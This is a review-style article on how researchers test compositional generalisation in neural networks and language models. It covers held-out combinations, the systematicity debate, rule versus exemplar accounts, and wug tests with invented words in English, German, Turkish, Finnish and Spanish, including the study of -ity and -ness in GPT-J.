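# Testing Compositional Generalisation in Neural Models with Made-up Words and Unseen Combinations

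## What these tests are and what they are meant to show

Compositional generalisation is the ability to correctly handle a new combination of known parts, put together in known ways. Suppose a learner knows that the command "run" calls for the action RUN, "run twice" for RUN RUN, and "jump" for JUMP. An experimenter then gives the learner a new command, "jump twice". People easily answer JUMP JUMP, and they can do the same with a newly invented verb. As Lake and Baroni observed in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), a person who learns what "dax" means immediately understands "dax twice".

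Psychologists have asked children to inflect invented words since the 1950s, and researchers now test neural networks with both made-up words and unseen combinations. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. Nobody writes a rule for "twice" into it. The tests are meant to show whether the network has learned something like that rule, or whether it handles new cases by their resemblance to its training examples.

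### A held-out combination

The experimenter's main tool is the choice of what to leave out of training. A basic part that enters into combinations, such as the word "jump", is a primitive, and a division of the data into training and test items is a split. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state exactly what a split must satisfy. Let P be a set of primitives and R a set of rules for combining them. A combination is a pair (p, r), where p stands for the primitives involved and r for the rule that joins them, and C is a set of such pairs. The split must then meet three conditions:

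P_test ⊆ P_train  
R_test ⊆ R_train  
C_train ∩ C_test = ∅

Every primitive and every rule in the test also occurs in training, but no combination occurs in both. In the opening example, training supplies the primitives "run" and "jump", and "run twice" supplies the rule for "twice". "Jump twice" occurs only in the test, so it is a zero-shot combination, meaning that the model has seen no example of it. No learner could know what "twice" does if it were missing from training, so a wrong answer would not show a failure to generalise. If training included "jump twice", the model could answer correctly from memory alone.

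Tests that use nonce words (words made up for an experiment) relax the requirement that every part of a test item appear in training. The root is new by design, and only the endings and the patterns for attaching them occur in training. The experimenter can therefore be sure that the learner has no stored form of the word to recall.

Whether these conditions hold depends on how one analyses the data into parts and rules. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) notes that the general principle behind them, that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement, is empty until one has fixed a syntax and a theory of meaning. Otherwise, one can treat each whole sentence as a single part and never break the principle. The paper's test of recombination therefore specifies the parts. It uses two words that each occur in training but never together, and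 the pair must be plausible given the rest of the data. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should understand "brown cat".

Splits that meet the conditions can still differ greatly in difficulty. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) revives a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner who has seen "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only what Hadley called weak systematicity to process "Mary loves John", because each word has already appeared in the same position. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses. Strong systematicity means handling a word in a position it never occupied in training. "Jump twice" requires this kind of generalisation because "jump" appeared only on its own in training.

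### The models and how researchers test them

One of the two kinds of model that recur in this research is the sequence-to-sequence network, which turns one string of symbols into another. In Lake and Baroni's version, an encoder reads the command word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, and a decoder uses that list to produce the actions one at a time. After each training item, an algorithm compares the output with the correct one and adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to reduce the error. Lake and Baroni started with random weights, ran 100,000 of these trials, and then tested the network on the withheld commands. The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items whose whole output is correct.

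A pretrained language model has already learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Researchers may train it further on the training half of a split and score it by exact match, as Fu and Liu did with models of seven and eight billion weights. Or they may leave the weights unchanged and compare the probabilities the model gives to different answers. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They gave the open model GPT-J invented adjectives and recorded which of two possible nouns the model gave a higher probability, averaging over twelve wordings of the prompt. Because experimenters did not choose the original training text of such a model, they cannot assume that a combination is new to it.

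### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Much of the interest in these tests comes from a dispute in the 1980s. Connectionism, which tried to explain the mind using networks of simple connected units, was gaining ground on the older view that thinking is computation over symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended the older view, which they called Classical. Both camps accepted that the mind has internal states that represent things, but they disagreed about how those states relate to one another.

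Two claims define a Classical model. The first is that its representations have combinatorial structure, which means that some are atomic, others contain them as parts, and the meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. The second is that its processes are sensitive to that structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate both with the inference from "A and B" to "A". A Classical machine has the expression "A&B" on its tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. The same operation works however complicated P and Q are. In a simple network, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The first node has no parts, even though the theorist's label for it does, so a connection that takes the network from "A and B" to "A" does not let it infer "C" from "C and D".

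One traditional reason for thinking that human minds are Classical was productivity, the ability to handle combinations longer or more deeply nested than any met before. People seem able, in principle, to understand indefinitely many sentences, and a finite mind can do that only by building complex representations out of simpler ones. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have this ability. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory and replied that other nested sentences, like the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, are easy to follow. But they were willing to set productivity aside, because they thought they could reach the same conclusion from a premise that nobody would reject.

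That premise is systematicity, meaning that anyone who can process one combination can also process others built from the same parts in the same way.

1. No native speaker understands "John loves the girl" and fails to understand "the girl loves John".
2. Someone who learned English by memorising a huge phrase book could easily have that gap, since one can learn any entry without the others. If sentences were unstructured wholes, the absence of such gaps would be a mystery.
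3. If sentences have constituents, the absence of gaps is what one would expect. A speaker who knows that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, has both sentences at once. The words must also mean roughly the same in each, which is why an idiom like "kicked the bucket" falls outside the pattern.
4. To understand a sentence is to think the thought that it expresses, so thoughts come in the same related families. The mental representations of the two thoughts must then consist of the same parts.
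5. The same holds for reasoning. Nobody infers P from "P and Q and R" but balks at "P and Q", and a process that responds to the form of a representation explains why.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind with arbitrary gaps "punctate" and held that no such minds exist. They objected that connectionist principles nevertheless allow them. For example, one could wire a network that simplifies premises with one, three or five conjuncts but fails on those with two, four or six. They expected connectionists to answer that they could choose to build only networks without gaps. They replied that this stipulates the fact to be explained, and that one would still need a mechanism that enforces it.

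Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to a network that merely implements a Classical system. A conventional computer's circuits are a web of elements through which electrical activity spreads, but its programs operate on symbols. A brain might be a network in the same sense, and the psychological explanation would then belong to the symbol system. *Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma: a connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought.

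Critics attacked the argument in two ways. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had never renounced structured representations and had often tried to build them into networks; Paul Smolensky's tensor products are the best-known scheme. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa applied the objection to Classical systems. As *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, he argued that compositional representations do not entail systematic relations between thoughts either. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, grant the logical point and illustrate it with a symbol system that has a three-place relation, the terms a, b and c, and a clause that allows only a in the first place and only b and c in the others. This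 system can represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". They reply that somebody had to add the clause, whereas the simpler grammar is systematic without any addition. This is a fair reply, but it turns the argument into a comparison of how easily each architecture achieves systematicity, which no longer proves that a network cannot be systematic.

The argument also fits awkwardly with the experiments that cite it. Goodale and Mascarenhas insist that the dispute was always about how to explain systematic behaviour, never about whether a network could produce it. They imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce faultless behaviour, and it may even be the most efficient way to store so small a language, but it would not explain why every such mind has all four sentences and none has only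 three. A test with held-out combinations rules out the bare list, which has no entry for a sentence left out of training, but it does not supply that explanation.

Researchers therefore disagree about what would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. For Goodale and Mascarenhas, an answer would have to explain why systematicity must appear. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, hold that one compositional network would not contradict the 1988 paper, which set no limit on what networks can implement, but that a training method that reliably produces such networks would contradict its main criticism. Vegner and colleagues look for systematic behaviour in a model that has been shown to lack systematic representations. A single accuracy figure cannot meet any of these standards. The second requires many training runs, and the third requires examining the network's internal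 states.

### Rules and remembered examples

Most of the experiments address a more modest question, which is how a model handles the new items it gets right. Hupkes and colleagues observe that any model that succeeds outside its training set must have recombined something, so the interesting issue is which parts and which rules it uses. Psychologists have long distinguished two broad kinds of generalisation, rule-based and exemplar-based (or analogical). A rule-based learner applies a general statement to every member of a class, whatever stored items a new member resembles. An exemplar-based learner treats a new item as similar stored items were treated, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

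Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish using a rule from comparing with remembered examples by how a learner matches stored information with a new item. A rule's condition either matches a new word or does not, whereas a remembered word matches it to some degree. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, draw the distinction by how many features a decision uses. A rule uses only the few needed to separate the categories, while comparison with exemplars uses many or all of them, so this description allows for intermediate cases.

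On a regular pattern, the two mechanisms give the same output. English adjectives in -ish form nouns in -ness, as "selfish" gives "selfishness". In the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-J, Hofmann and colleagues counted 1,502 such nouns in -ness and none in -ity. Given the invented adjective "friquish", a learner with the rule "adjectives in -ish take -ness" produces "friquishness". A learner without any rule compares "friquish" with the adjectives it remembers, finds that the closest ones all take -ness, and also produces "friquishness". The exact measure of similarity doesn't matter as long as other adjectives in -ish count most. Hofmann and colleagues built a computer model of each kind, and both chose -ness for every invented adjective in this class. If a language model does the same, its choice is therefore not evidence that it uses a rule.

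The same doubt applies to "jump twice". A learner may have the rule that "twice" repeats whatever action comes before it, or it may have treated "jump" as similar to "run", recalled RUN RUN, and replaced each RUN with JUMP.

Passing a test does not always show the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers long used a matching task to test whether animals grasp the relation "same" or "different". For example, an animal that sees two red shapes should choose two blue shapes over two shapes of different colours. Vegner and colleagues describe later work showing that some animals solved the task by responding to how varied the items were, which does not require grasping the relation. Failure is also ambiguous, because a distracted child may not show what they know, and one component of a network may hold well-structured representations that a later component distorts before they reach the output.

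### Telling the two apart

The mechanisms produce the same output on regular patterns, so an experimenter needs items on which their outputs differ. There are several ways to find such items.

- Use a pattern with exceptions or competing outcomes. Adjectives in -ive form nouns with both -ity and -ness, so a rule for the class and a comparison with the nearest neighbours can choose differently for the same invented word.
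- Vary frequency. Type frequency is the number of different words that show a pattern, and token frequency is the number of times those words occur in text. A rule for -ish covers a rare adjective as firmly as a common one. Memory for examples should give firmer answers for words that training repeated often.
- Vary similarity to stored items while keeping the class the same. A rule predicts level performance across the class. Reliance on exemplars predicts a decline as the new item grows less familiar.
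- Look at the errors. Children sometimes say "goed" or "breaked", and Hupkes and colleagues take the use of a rule where the data contradict it as a sign that the learner has internalised the rule. Errors can point the other way as well: Fu and Liu found that models trained to imitate target outputs often fell back on familiar training structures when they got a new combination wrong.
- Count the examples needed. A learner that has the rule for "twice" needs to learn "jump" only once. One that depends on resemblance needs to meet "jump" in enough company to place it beside "run". Lake and Baroni suspect that a lack of systematicity partly accounts for the large amounts of data that neural networks require.

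None of these is decisive alone, partly because rules need not be few and rigid. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, built a model with many rules and no analogy, and gave each rule a confidence score based on how well it works across the vocabulary. Such a model can rate one form only slightly above another, so graded answers alone do not rule out rules. The psychologist Tenenbaum treated rules and similarity as special cases of a single scheme of Bayesian inference, in which the examples determine whether generalisation looks rule-based or similarity-based.

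Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected to a proposal that defined a process by one of its consequences. The proposal was roughly to call a learner rule-based whenever similarity makes no difference to its answers. Under such a definition, the exemplar model in the friquish case would count as a rule, because it gives the same answer for every invented word in the class.

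## Inflecting made-up words, from past-tense networks to chatbots

The psychologist Jean Berko published the best-known test with made-up words in 1958. She showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature and told them, "This is a wug." Then she showed them two and had them finish the sentence "Now there are two ..." Children and adults can both supply "wugs" and turn an invented verb "wug" into "wugged". Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, take this to show that memory alone cannot account for knowledge of English morphology, the way the language builds words from smaller parts.

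A child who says "dogs" may simply be repeating a word they have heard, but nobody has said "wugs" to them before. They could still form the plural from the resemblance to "bug" and "bugs", and Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, point out that Berko's drawings also allowed children to rely on meaning. A child who thinks the wug is a kind of bird may use the new noun wherever "bird" can go.

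Most of the later argument was about the English past tense, which has one dominant pattern and a couple of hundred exceptions. The regular ending has three pronunciations, depending on the verb's last sound. After t or d it adds a syllable ("patted"), after other voiceless consonants it is a t sound ("sacked"), and elsewhere it is a d sound ("sagged"). Some irregular verbs stand alone, like "go" and "went", while others belong to small families, like "sing" and "sang". Children often say "came" at first, then "comed", and later "came" again. They rarely blend the two patterns into "camed", and they rarely give a regular verb an irregular form, such as "pang" for "pinged".

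### A network without rules

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, the connectionists who had doubted that language is productive, built a network that turned verb stems into past tenses without any explicit rule. It used the same set of connections for regular and irregular verbs.

The network had a fixed number of input units, but words vary in length. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore represented each word as the set of its three-sound sequences, with # marking the edges. "Cat" became #ka, kat and at#. They then broke each sequence into triples of phonetic features, such as whether a sound is a vowel, so that similar words would share units. Kirov and Cotterell restate the network in modern notation. Let π(x) be the list of features for a stem x, with 1 for each feature present and −1 for each one absent. The network computes

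Wπ(x) + b

where W is a table of connection weights and b a list of constants. A positive result for a feature means that the past tense should contain it.

The model's output was a list of features, and finding the word that best fitted it required too much computation. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore did part of the work themselves, picking likely candidates for each test verb by hand, such as "break", "broke", "brake" and "braked". They then took the candidate closest to the output.

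Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988, showing that the three-sound code loses information. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight), which contain the same set of three-sound sequences, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" consist of the same sounds but share no sequence. The network also generalised poorly to verbs outside its training set. Pinker and Prince proposed two separate mechanisms instead: a rule for regular verbs, and memory for irregular ones, with occasional analogy to remembered forms.

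On their account, the regular past tense is all or nothing, so a new verb's resemblance to familiar regular verbs should make no difference. Albright and Hayes tested this in 2003 with the many-rule model from the previous section. As Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) explain in *Are we there yet?*, one of the model's rules adds a syllable to verbs ending in t or d, such as "want" and "need", and another changes the vowel of verbs like "read", "lead" and "breed". The invented verb "gleed" fits both rules, so the model produces "gleeded" and "gled" and scores each by the confidence of its rule. The model also has several rules for the regular ending, some of them narrow and very reliable. An invented verb that falls under such a rule lies in what Albright and Hayes called an island of reliability, and its regular form should sound especially good.

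Participants heard nonce verbs such as "spling" and "dize" and produced past tenses for them. In a second experiment they also rated possible past tenses, such as "scrided", "scrode" and "scrid" for "scride". They treated verbs inside and outside the islands differently. This result counts against an all-or-nothing regular rule, but it gives little support to a network without rules, because the model that predicted the result consists entirely of rules.

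### Modern networks and human answers

By 2018 better networks had removed most of the technical objections. Kirov and Cotterell used an encoder-decoder that reads a verb one sound at a time and writes its past tense the same way, so it needs neither three-sound sequences nor hand-picked candidates. It reached near-perfect accuracy on the regular and irregular verbs in its training set. They chose not to argue about whether it had learned rules, because they would call any system that picks up predictable patterns rule-governed. They claimed that its handling of Albright and Hayes's nonce verbs was close to people's, and closer than the rule model's.

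Corkery and colleagues examined that claim by training the same kind of network twenty times from different random starting weights. Ten runs used Albright and Hayes's list of 4,253 verbs, and the other ten used Kirov and Cotterell's slightly shorter one. On average, the networks got more than 99% of their training verbs right. The researchers then compared the probability each network gave to a nonce past tense with the share of people who had produced that form, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell had trained a single network, and their figures were at the high end of these ranges.

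Part of this instability could come from the measure. The networks usually put more than 98% of the probability on one form, so tiny differences could reorder the rest. Corkery and colleagues therefore also counted how often a network's five most likely outputs included every past tense that Albright and Hayes had considered plausible. That share also varied, from 39% to 47% on the longer list. The second most likely form was rarely the same across networks, even though the first mostly was.

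If each network is treated as a single speaker, some variation between networks is to be expected. Corkery and colleagues therefore trained fifty networks and sampled a hundred past tenses per verb from each. Like people's answers, the pooled answers contained more irregular forms for nonce verbs that resembled many real irregulars. Verb by verb, however, they still matched people's answers less well than the older rule model did. A network's near-perfect performance on known verbs is evidently not enough to predict how it will treat new ones, and a result from one trained network may not hold for another.

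English is also a weak test because about 95% of the verbs in Albright and Hayes's list are regular, so a network that extends the most common pattern gives the same answers as a speaker with a default rule. German plurals can separate the two possibilities because German has eight ways to form a plural, none of which covers a majority of nouns. The most common ending is -en, but Gary Marcus and colleagues argued in 1995 that speakers treat the less frequent -s as the default for new nouns. In *Inflecting when there's no majority*, McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) found encoder-decoders limited as cognitive models of this system. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, a study of Spanish verbs, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) cite both that result and Corkery and colleagues' as evidence that such networks correlate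 poorly with human answers.

### Chatbots in several languages

The earlier networks had trained only on lists of verbs or nouns. A chatbot is a pretrained language model, so the experimenter controls only the prompt. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, tested the version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5 in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. They varied whether the prompt included a sentence of context and how many worked examples it gave. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the five forms that people produced most often, except in Turkish, where only one form is correct.

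| Language and task | ChatGPT, worst to best prompt | Best purpose-built system | One person scored against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| English past tense, 50 verbs | 58–83% | 100% | 88% |
| German plural, 174 nouns | 85–89% | 94% | 88% |
| Tamil past tense, 123 verbs | 0–43% | 63% | 44% |
| Turkish accusative, 10 nouns | 3–59% | 68% | not applicable |

The model could thus look weak or fairly competent on the same English words, depending on the prompt. It did worst with a context sentence and no example, and best with a bare instruction and one example. In Turkish, it scored 3% with the bare instruction alone and 58% with one example added, so a single prompt can badly underestimate what a model can do.

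A simple program that learns which endings to attach from its training data got the top score in English. The most common human answer was always the regular form, so any system that correctly added -ed to everything would have scored 100%, however it worked.

Some of ChatGPT's errors had the right tense or number but were forms of a real word that resembles the invented one. It gave "did" as the past tense of "dedo", "blushed" for "blus" and "fried" for "fride". In German it gave "Sklaven" (slaves) as the plural of "Schlave". Weissweiler and colleagues call this a real word bias and suspect that the model does not apply a rule to the stem. They hypothesise that the prompt corresponds to a point in the model's space of representations, and that the model produces a familiar word if there is one nearby. The bias was strongest in English and German, where ChatGPT had the most training text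 and so presumably the most crowded space.

That would be a kind of exemplar-based generalisation, but how the researchers built the words may have encouraged it. They made the English items by changing one or two letters of real irregular verbs, so every item had a close real neighbour. A chatbot may also treat "blus" as a misspelling. The German nouns came from UniPseudo, a program that generates plausible words from a language's vocabulary. Hofmann and colleagues used the same program for the invented adjectives in their study of -ity and -ness.

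People make this kind of error too. In October 2025, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages (*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*). They made each noun by changing the first consonant of a real one, as in "bocket" and "capkin". Some people answered "fomputer" with forms of "computer", but the researchers did not observe this error in the models.

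Forty human participants per language averaged 84.8% in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral did so in English as well. BERT, an older, non-conversational model that fills in blanks, got almost nothing right. Excluding BERT, the models and the people did not differ significantly overall, but the models did better than people in English.

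Pantelidou and colleagues mainly wanted to know why accuracy differs between languages. Dang and colleagues had argued in 2024 that accuracy depends on how predictable a language's inflected forms are. It could instead depend on the amount of training text. AI companies do not disclose this, so Pantelidou and colleagues used the number of speakers as a stand-in. The models' accuracy tracked the number of speakers more closely than a score for grammatical complexity. The clearest case is Catalan, where the models were significantly less accurate than in Spanish. The two languages have nearly equal complexity scores (0.42 and 0.41), but Catalan has about 8 million speakers and Spanish about 488 million.

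Four languages are very few for comparing two explanations, and the order does not fit perfectly, since the models did slightly better in Spanish than in English. In some of the Catalan errors, the model added the right ending but misspelled the word, as in "fronjes" for "fronges". ChatGPT's better score in German than in English in 2023 also seems to go against this pattern, but Weissweiler and colleagues warn against comparing their languages directly, because they tested verbs in one and nouns in the other. Even a firm link with training data would not identify the mechanism, because a learner needs data both to discover a rule and to build up a stock of examples.

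### Longer words in Turkish and Finnish

English nouns and verbs take one ending at a time, but Turkish and Finnish words can carry a chain of affixes (endings and other attached parts), so researchers can also use them to test productivity. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) gave models a root and a shuffled list of affixes and had them assemble the word. For example, the root "bulaş" with "ma", "sa", "tır", "ydı" and "k" makes "bulaştırmasaydık".

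They also created a made-up root for every real root. In Turkish, a root's last vowel and consonant determine the form of its affixes, so they kept those two letters and replaced the others. Each made-up root therefore took exactly the same affixes as the real one. They also told the model which real word each made-up root stood for. The table shows GPT-4's exact-match accuracy in Turkish after five worked examples.

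| Number of affixes | GPT-4, real roots | GPT-4, nonce roots | People, nonce roots | Random order, nonce roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 72.0% | 95% | 48.7% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 95% | 15.3% |
| 4 | 43.7% | 37.3% | 100% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 23.9% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 28.0% | 11.6% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 20.6% | 10.1% | 80% | 0% |

The first row shows almost nothing, because a single affix can go in only one order. From two affixes on, GPT-4 scored between 6 and 16 percentage points lower with unfamiliar roots. A rule for ordering affixes should not depend on the root, so the gap suggests the model relied partly on familiar whole words. But most of the decline also occurs with real roots. The main difficulty was working out the order, and accuracy rose by as much as 20 points when the researchers listed the affixes in the correct order. The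 human figures are rougher, since they come from two speakers and ten items per row.

Finnish gave a similar result. GPT-4 scored 44.2% with real roots and 34.4% with nonce roots, while people scored 85.0% and 83.3%.

In a second task, the models judged whether an assembled word was grammatical. Ismayilzada and colleagues gave credit only when a model judged every arrangement of the same parts correctly, so the score measures systematicity. In Turkish, GPT-4 earned credit for 76.6% of real roots and 51.4% of made-up roots, while people stayed above 95% for both. These results are for GPT-4 as of early 2024, and later models may do considerably better.

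The Turkish items in the two chatbot studies measure different abilities. In Weissweiler and colleagues' study, the model had to work out the form of the ending, including the vowel that agrees with the root. Ismayilzada and colleagues supplied the affixes in their final form, so the model only had to find their order.

### What counts as a correct answer

Pantelidou and colleagues accepted only the regular plural. They counted "sunguses" as the correct plural of "sungus" and "sungi" as an error, even though some people and some models produced "sungi", which is a sensible analogy with "fungus" and "fungi". This kind of scoring penalises a learner for using analogy where the researchers expected a rule, and they acknowledge that such items probably lowered the English scores.

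Accepting the five most common human answers avoids this problem but treats a rare answer as equal to a popular one. As Weissweiler and colleagues accepted more human answers, ChatGPT fell further behind the best purpose-built systems. It tended to give either a very popular form or one that hardly anybody had produced, while the other systems' less popular answers were usually plausible.

A third method compares the whole spread of answers, as Corkery and colleagues did. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for language models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters, scores its two wug tasks by correlation. One entry, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), reports correlations near or below zero for all its models on invented adjectives and past tenses.

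A February 2026 study of Spanish verbs by Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues shows how much an average can hide. In the present tense of verbs like "poner" (to put), "pongo" (I put) shares its stem with all the subjunctive forms, such as "ponga", while the other indicative forms have a different stem, as in "pones". Nothing in the sound or meaning explains this grouping. Linguists call it the L-shaped pattern, after the shape it makes in a table of verb forms.

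The researchers trained five versions of a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on real Spanish verbs. They compared the networks with people using a 2015 experiment in which Andrew Nevins and colleagues showed 107 Spanish speakers two forms of an invented verb and asked for a third. When a tenth of the training verbs were L-shaped, close to the natural share, the networks produced the expected stem 43–49% of the time. People did so only 33% of the time, so the networks appear to have done better.

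The results look different when separated by form. People extended the special stem more often to the "I" form (37%) than to the subjunctive (27–29%). Three of the five versions did the reverse, with 79–88% in the subjunctive and 0–4% in the "I" form. The other two scored about the same on every form. None of the five generalised as people did, and the higher average only meant closer agreement with a pattern that speakers seldom followed. Nevins and colleagues had concluded that the pattern has no psychological reality for speakers, though later researchers dispute this.

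The stems of the nonce verbs alternated between sounds such as s and t ("bus-" and "but-"), which no real Spanish verb does. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may have failed because of the unfamiliar sounds rather than because they had missed the pattern.

### Tokens, sounds and meanings

Kirov and Cotterell's network took individual sounds as input, whereas a chatbot takes tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. An invented word usually splits into several tokens, which may not match its root and ending. Low scores could therefore result from this splitting rather than from a failure to generalise.

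The evidence so far gives this explanation little support. Weissweiler and colleagues found no significant difference in ChatGPT's accuracy between nonce words that split into few tokens and those that split into many. When Ismayilzada and colleagues split Turkish words at GPT-4's token boundaries instead of between affixes, GPT-4 assembled them about equally well. They ran this check only with real roots, so it does not show whether the same holds for made-up ones.

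Tokens also don't show pronunciation, which governs many endings. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an" in three open models with one to three billion weights. This choice depends on sound, not spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". A model stores each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Kim and Lee trained a simple classifier to tell from the embedding whether a word begins with a vowel sound, using only words whose spelling agrees with their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". When tested on words whose spelling and sound disagree, it classified 41 of 41 correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma, so the embeddings contain information about sound.

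To test whether the models use this information, Kim and Lee generated 500 artificial embeddings to serve as nonce words. The embeddings resembled those of real words, and Kim and Lee varied only the component that marks a vowel sound. As they increased it, all three models shifted from "a" towards "an". These tokens were new to the models, so the models could not have stored an article for them. Kim and Lee call this behaviour rule-like but state that their experiments cannot show whether the models apply a symbolic rule.

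Newer chatbots can also classify invented words. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly sorted 19 of 20 invented adjectives that belonged to a restricted class, all 20 ordinary ones, and every invented verb. The verbs appeared in sentences that showed whether each one described a transfer or a motion, so the model could rely on meaning.

Wilson and Frank tried to remove that help. They taught people and several small language models the verb "blorked" in active sentences only, then tested them on the passive, as in "has been blorked by". In one experiment, the things that blorked were all white and the things they blorked were all red, which fits no known English verb. People placed the nouns correctly in the passive about as reliably as in the active, while every model did worse. The models succeeded only when "blorked" could mean something like an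 existing verb, as when people blorked drinks. The largest model had fewer than three billion weights, so the result may not apply to chatbots like GPT-5.4.

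## Choosing between -ity and -ness for made-up adjectives

A language model could form "wugs" or "wugged" by rule or by analogy, so a correct answer does not show which it used. Without a chatbot's training text, researchers also cannot work out what either mechanism would have produced from it. Hofmann and colleagues (PNAS, May 2025) addressed both problems by studying two competing endings, -ity and -ness, in GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public. They gave the words in that text to a rule-based model and an exemplar-based model, then checked which better predicted GPT-J's answers for words that do not occur in the text.

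The study covered four classes of adjectives. Those in -able mostly take -ity ("availability"), those in -ish take -ness, and those in -ive and -ous can take either. The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each class, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor their possible -ity and -ness nouns occur in the Pile, GPT-J's training text. The twelve prompts for GPT-J ranged from an instruction to turn the adjective into a noun to the bare adjective followed by an arrow.

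### The rule model

The rule model is the Minimal Generalization Learner, which Albright and Hayes built for the English past tense. Their paper *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* describes how it forms its rules. It starts from pairs of related words, such as "miss" and "missed". The change here is an added t sound, and the context is everything before it, so the first rule covers only "miss". "Press" and "pressed" show the same change, so the model compares the two contexts and keeps what they share, an s after a certain kind of vowel. Repeating this over the whole vocabulary produces a long list of rules, from very narrow ones to one that covers every regular verb.

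Each rule then receives a score. Its scope, n, is the number of training words to which it could apply, and its hits, x, are the words for which it gives the right result. The ratio x/n is the rule's reliability. A rule that is right for 990 words out of 1,000 deserves more trust than one that is right for 5 out of 5, so the model lowers the scores of rules with little evidence behind them:

p* = (x + 0.5) / (n + 1)  
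confidence = p* − z √( p*(1 − p*) / n )

The constant z sets how severe the correction is. If z is 1.15, for example, the rule with 5 out of 5 scores 0.77 and the rule with 990 out of 1,000 scores 0.99. Given a new word, the model finds the rule with the highest confidence score for each possible change, then ranks first the change whose rule scores highest.

In the *Supplementary Information* to a study of English past tenses, Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020) work through the invented verb "splive". One rule adds a d sound after v, s and similar consonants. It is right for 698 of the 712 verbs it applies to, so its reliability is 0.98. Another rule changes the vowel of "drive" to that of "drove". It is right for "drive", "strive" and "dive" but wrong for five other verbs, including "arrive" and "thrive", so its reliability is 0.375. The model therefore ranks "splived" above "splove".

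### The exemplar model

The Generalized Context Model comes from the psychologist Robert Nosofsky's work on how people sort things into categories. It forms no rules. It stores all the training words and compares a new word with each of them. The distance d between two words is the total cost of turning one into the other. Adding or removing a sound costs 1, and replacing a sound costs less the more alike the two sounds are. The model converts the distance between a new word i and a stored word j into a similarity:

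η(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j) / s)

The constant s controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. At 0.4, the value that Albright and Hayes used for verbs, a stored word at distance 1 counts about twelve times as much as one at distance 2. At 0.9, the value that Rácz and colleagues preferred, it counts only three times as much. The support for -ness is then the share of the total similarity that comes from adjectives with a noun in -ness:

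support for -ness = Σ η(i, j) over adjectives with -ness / Σ η(i, k) over all stored adjectives

The model calculates support for -ity in the same way and chooses the ending with more support, so a few very similar words can outweigh many dissimilar ones. For "splive", the stored verbs include 1,301 regular ones and only 14 that behave like "drive", but the regular form scores no more than 0.57 out of 1.

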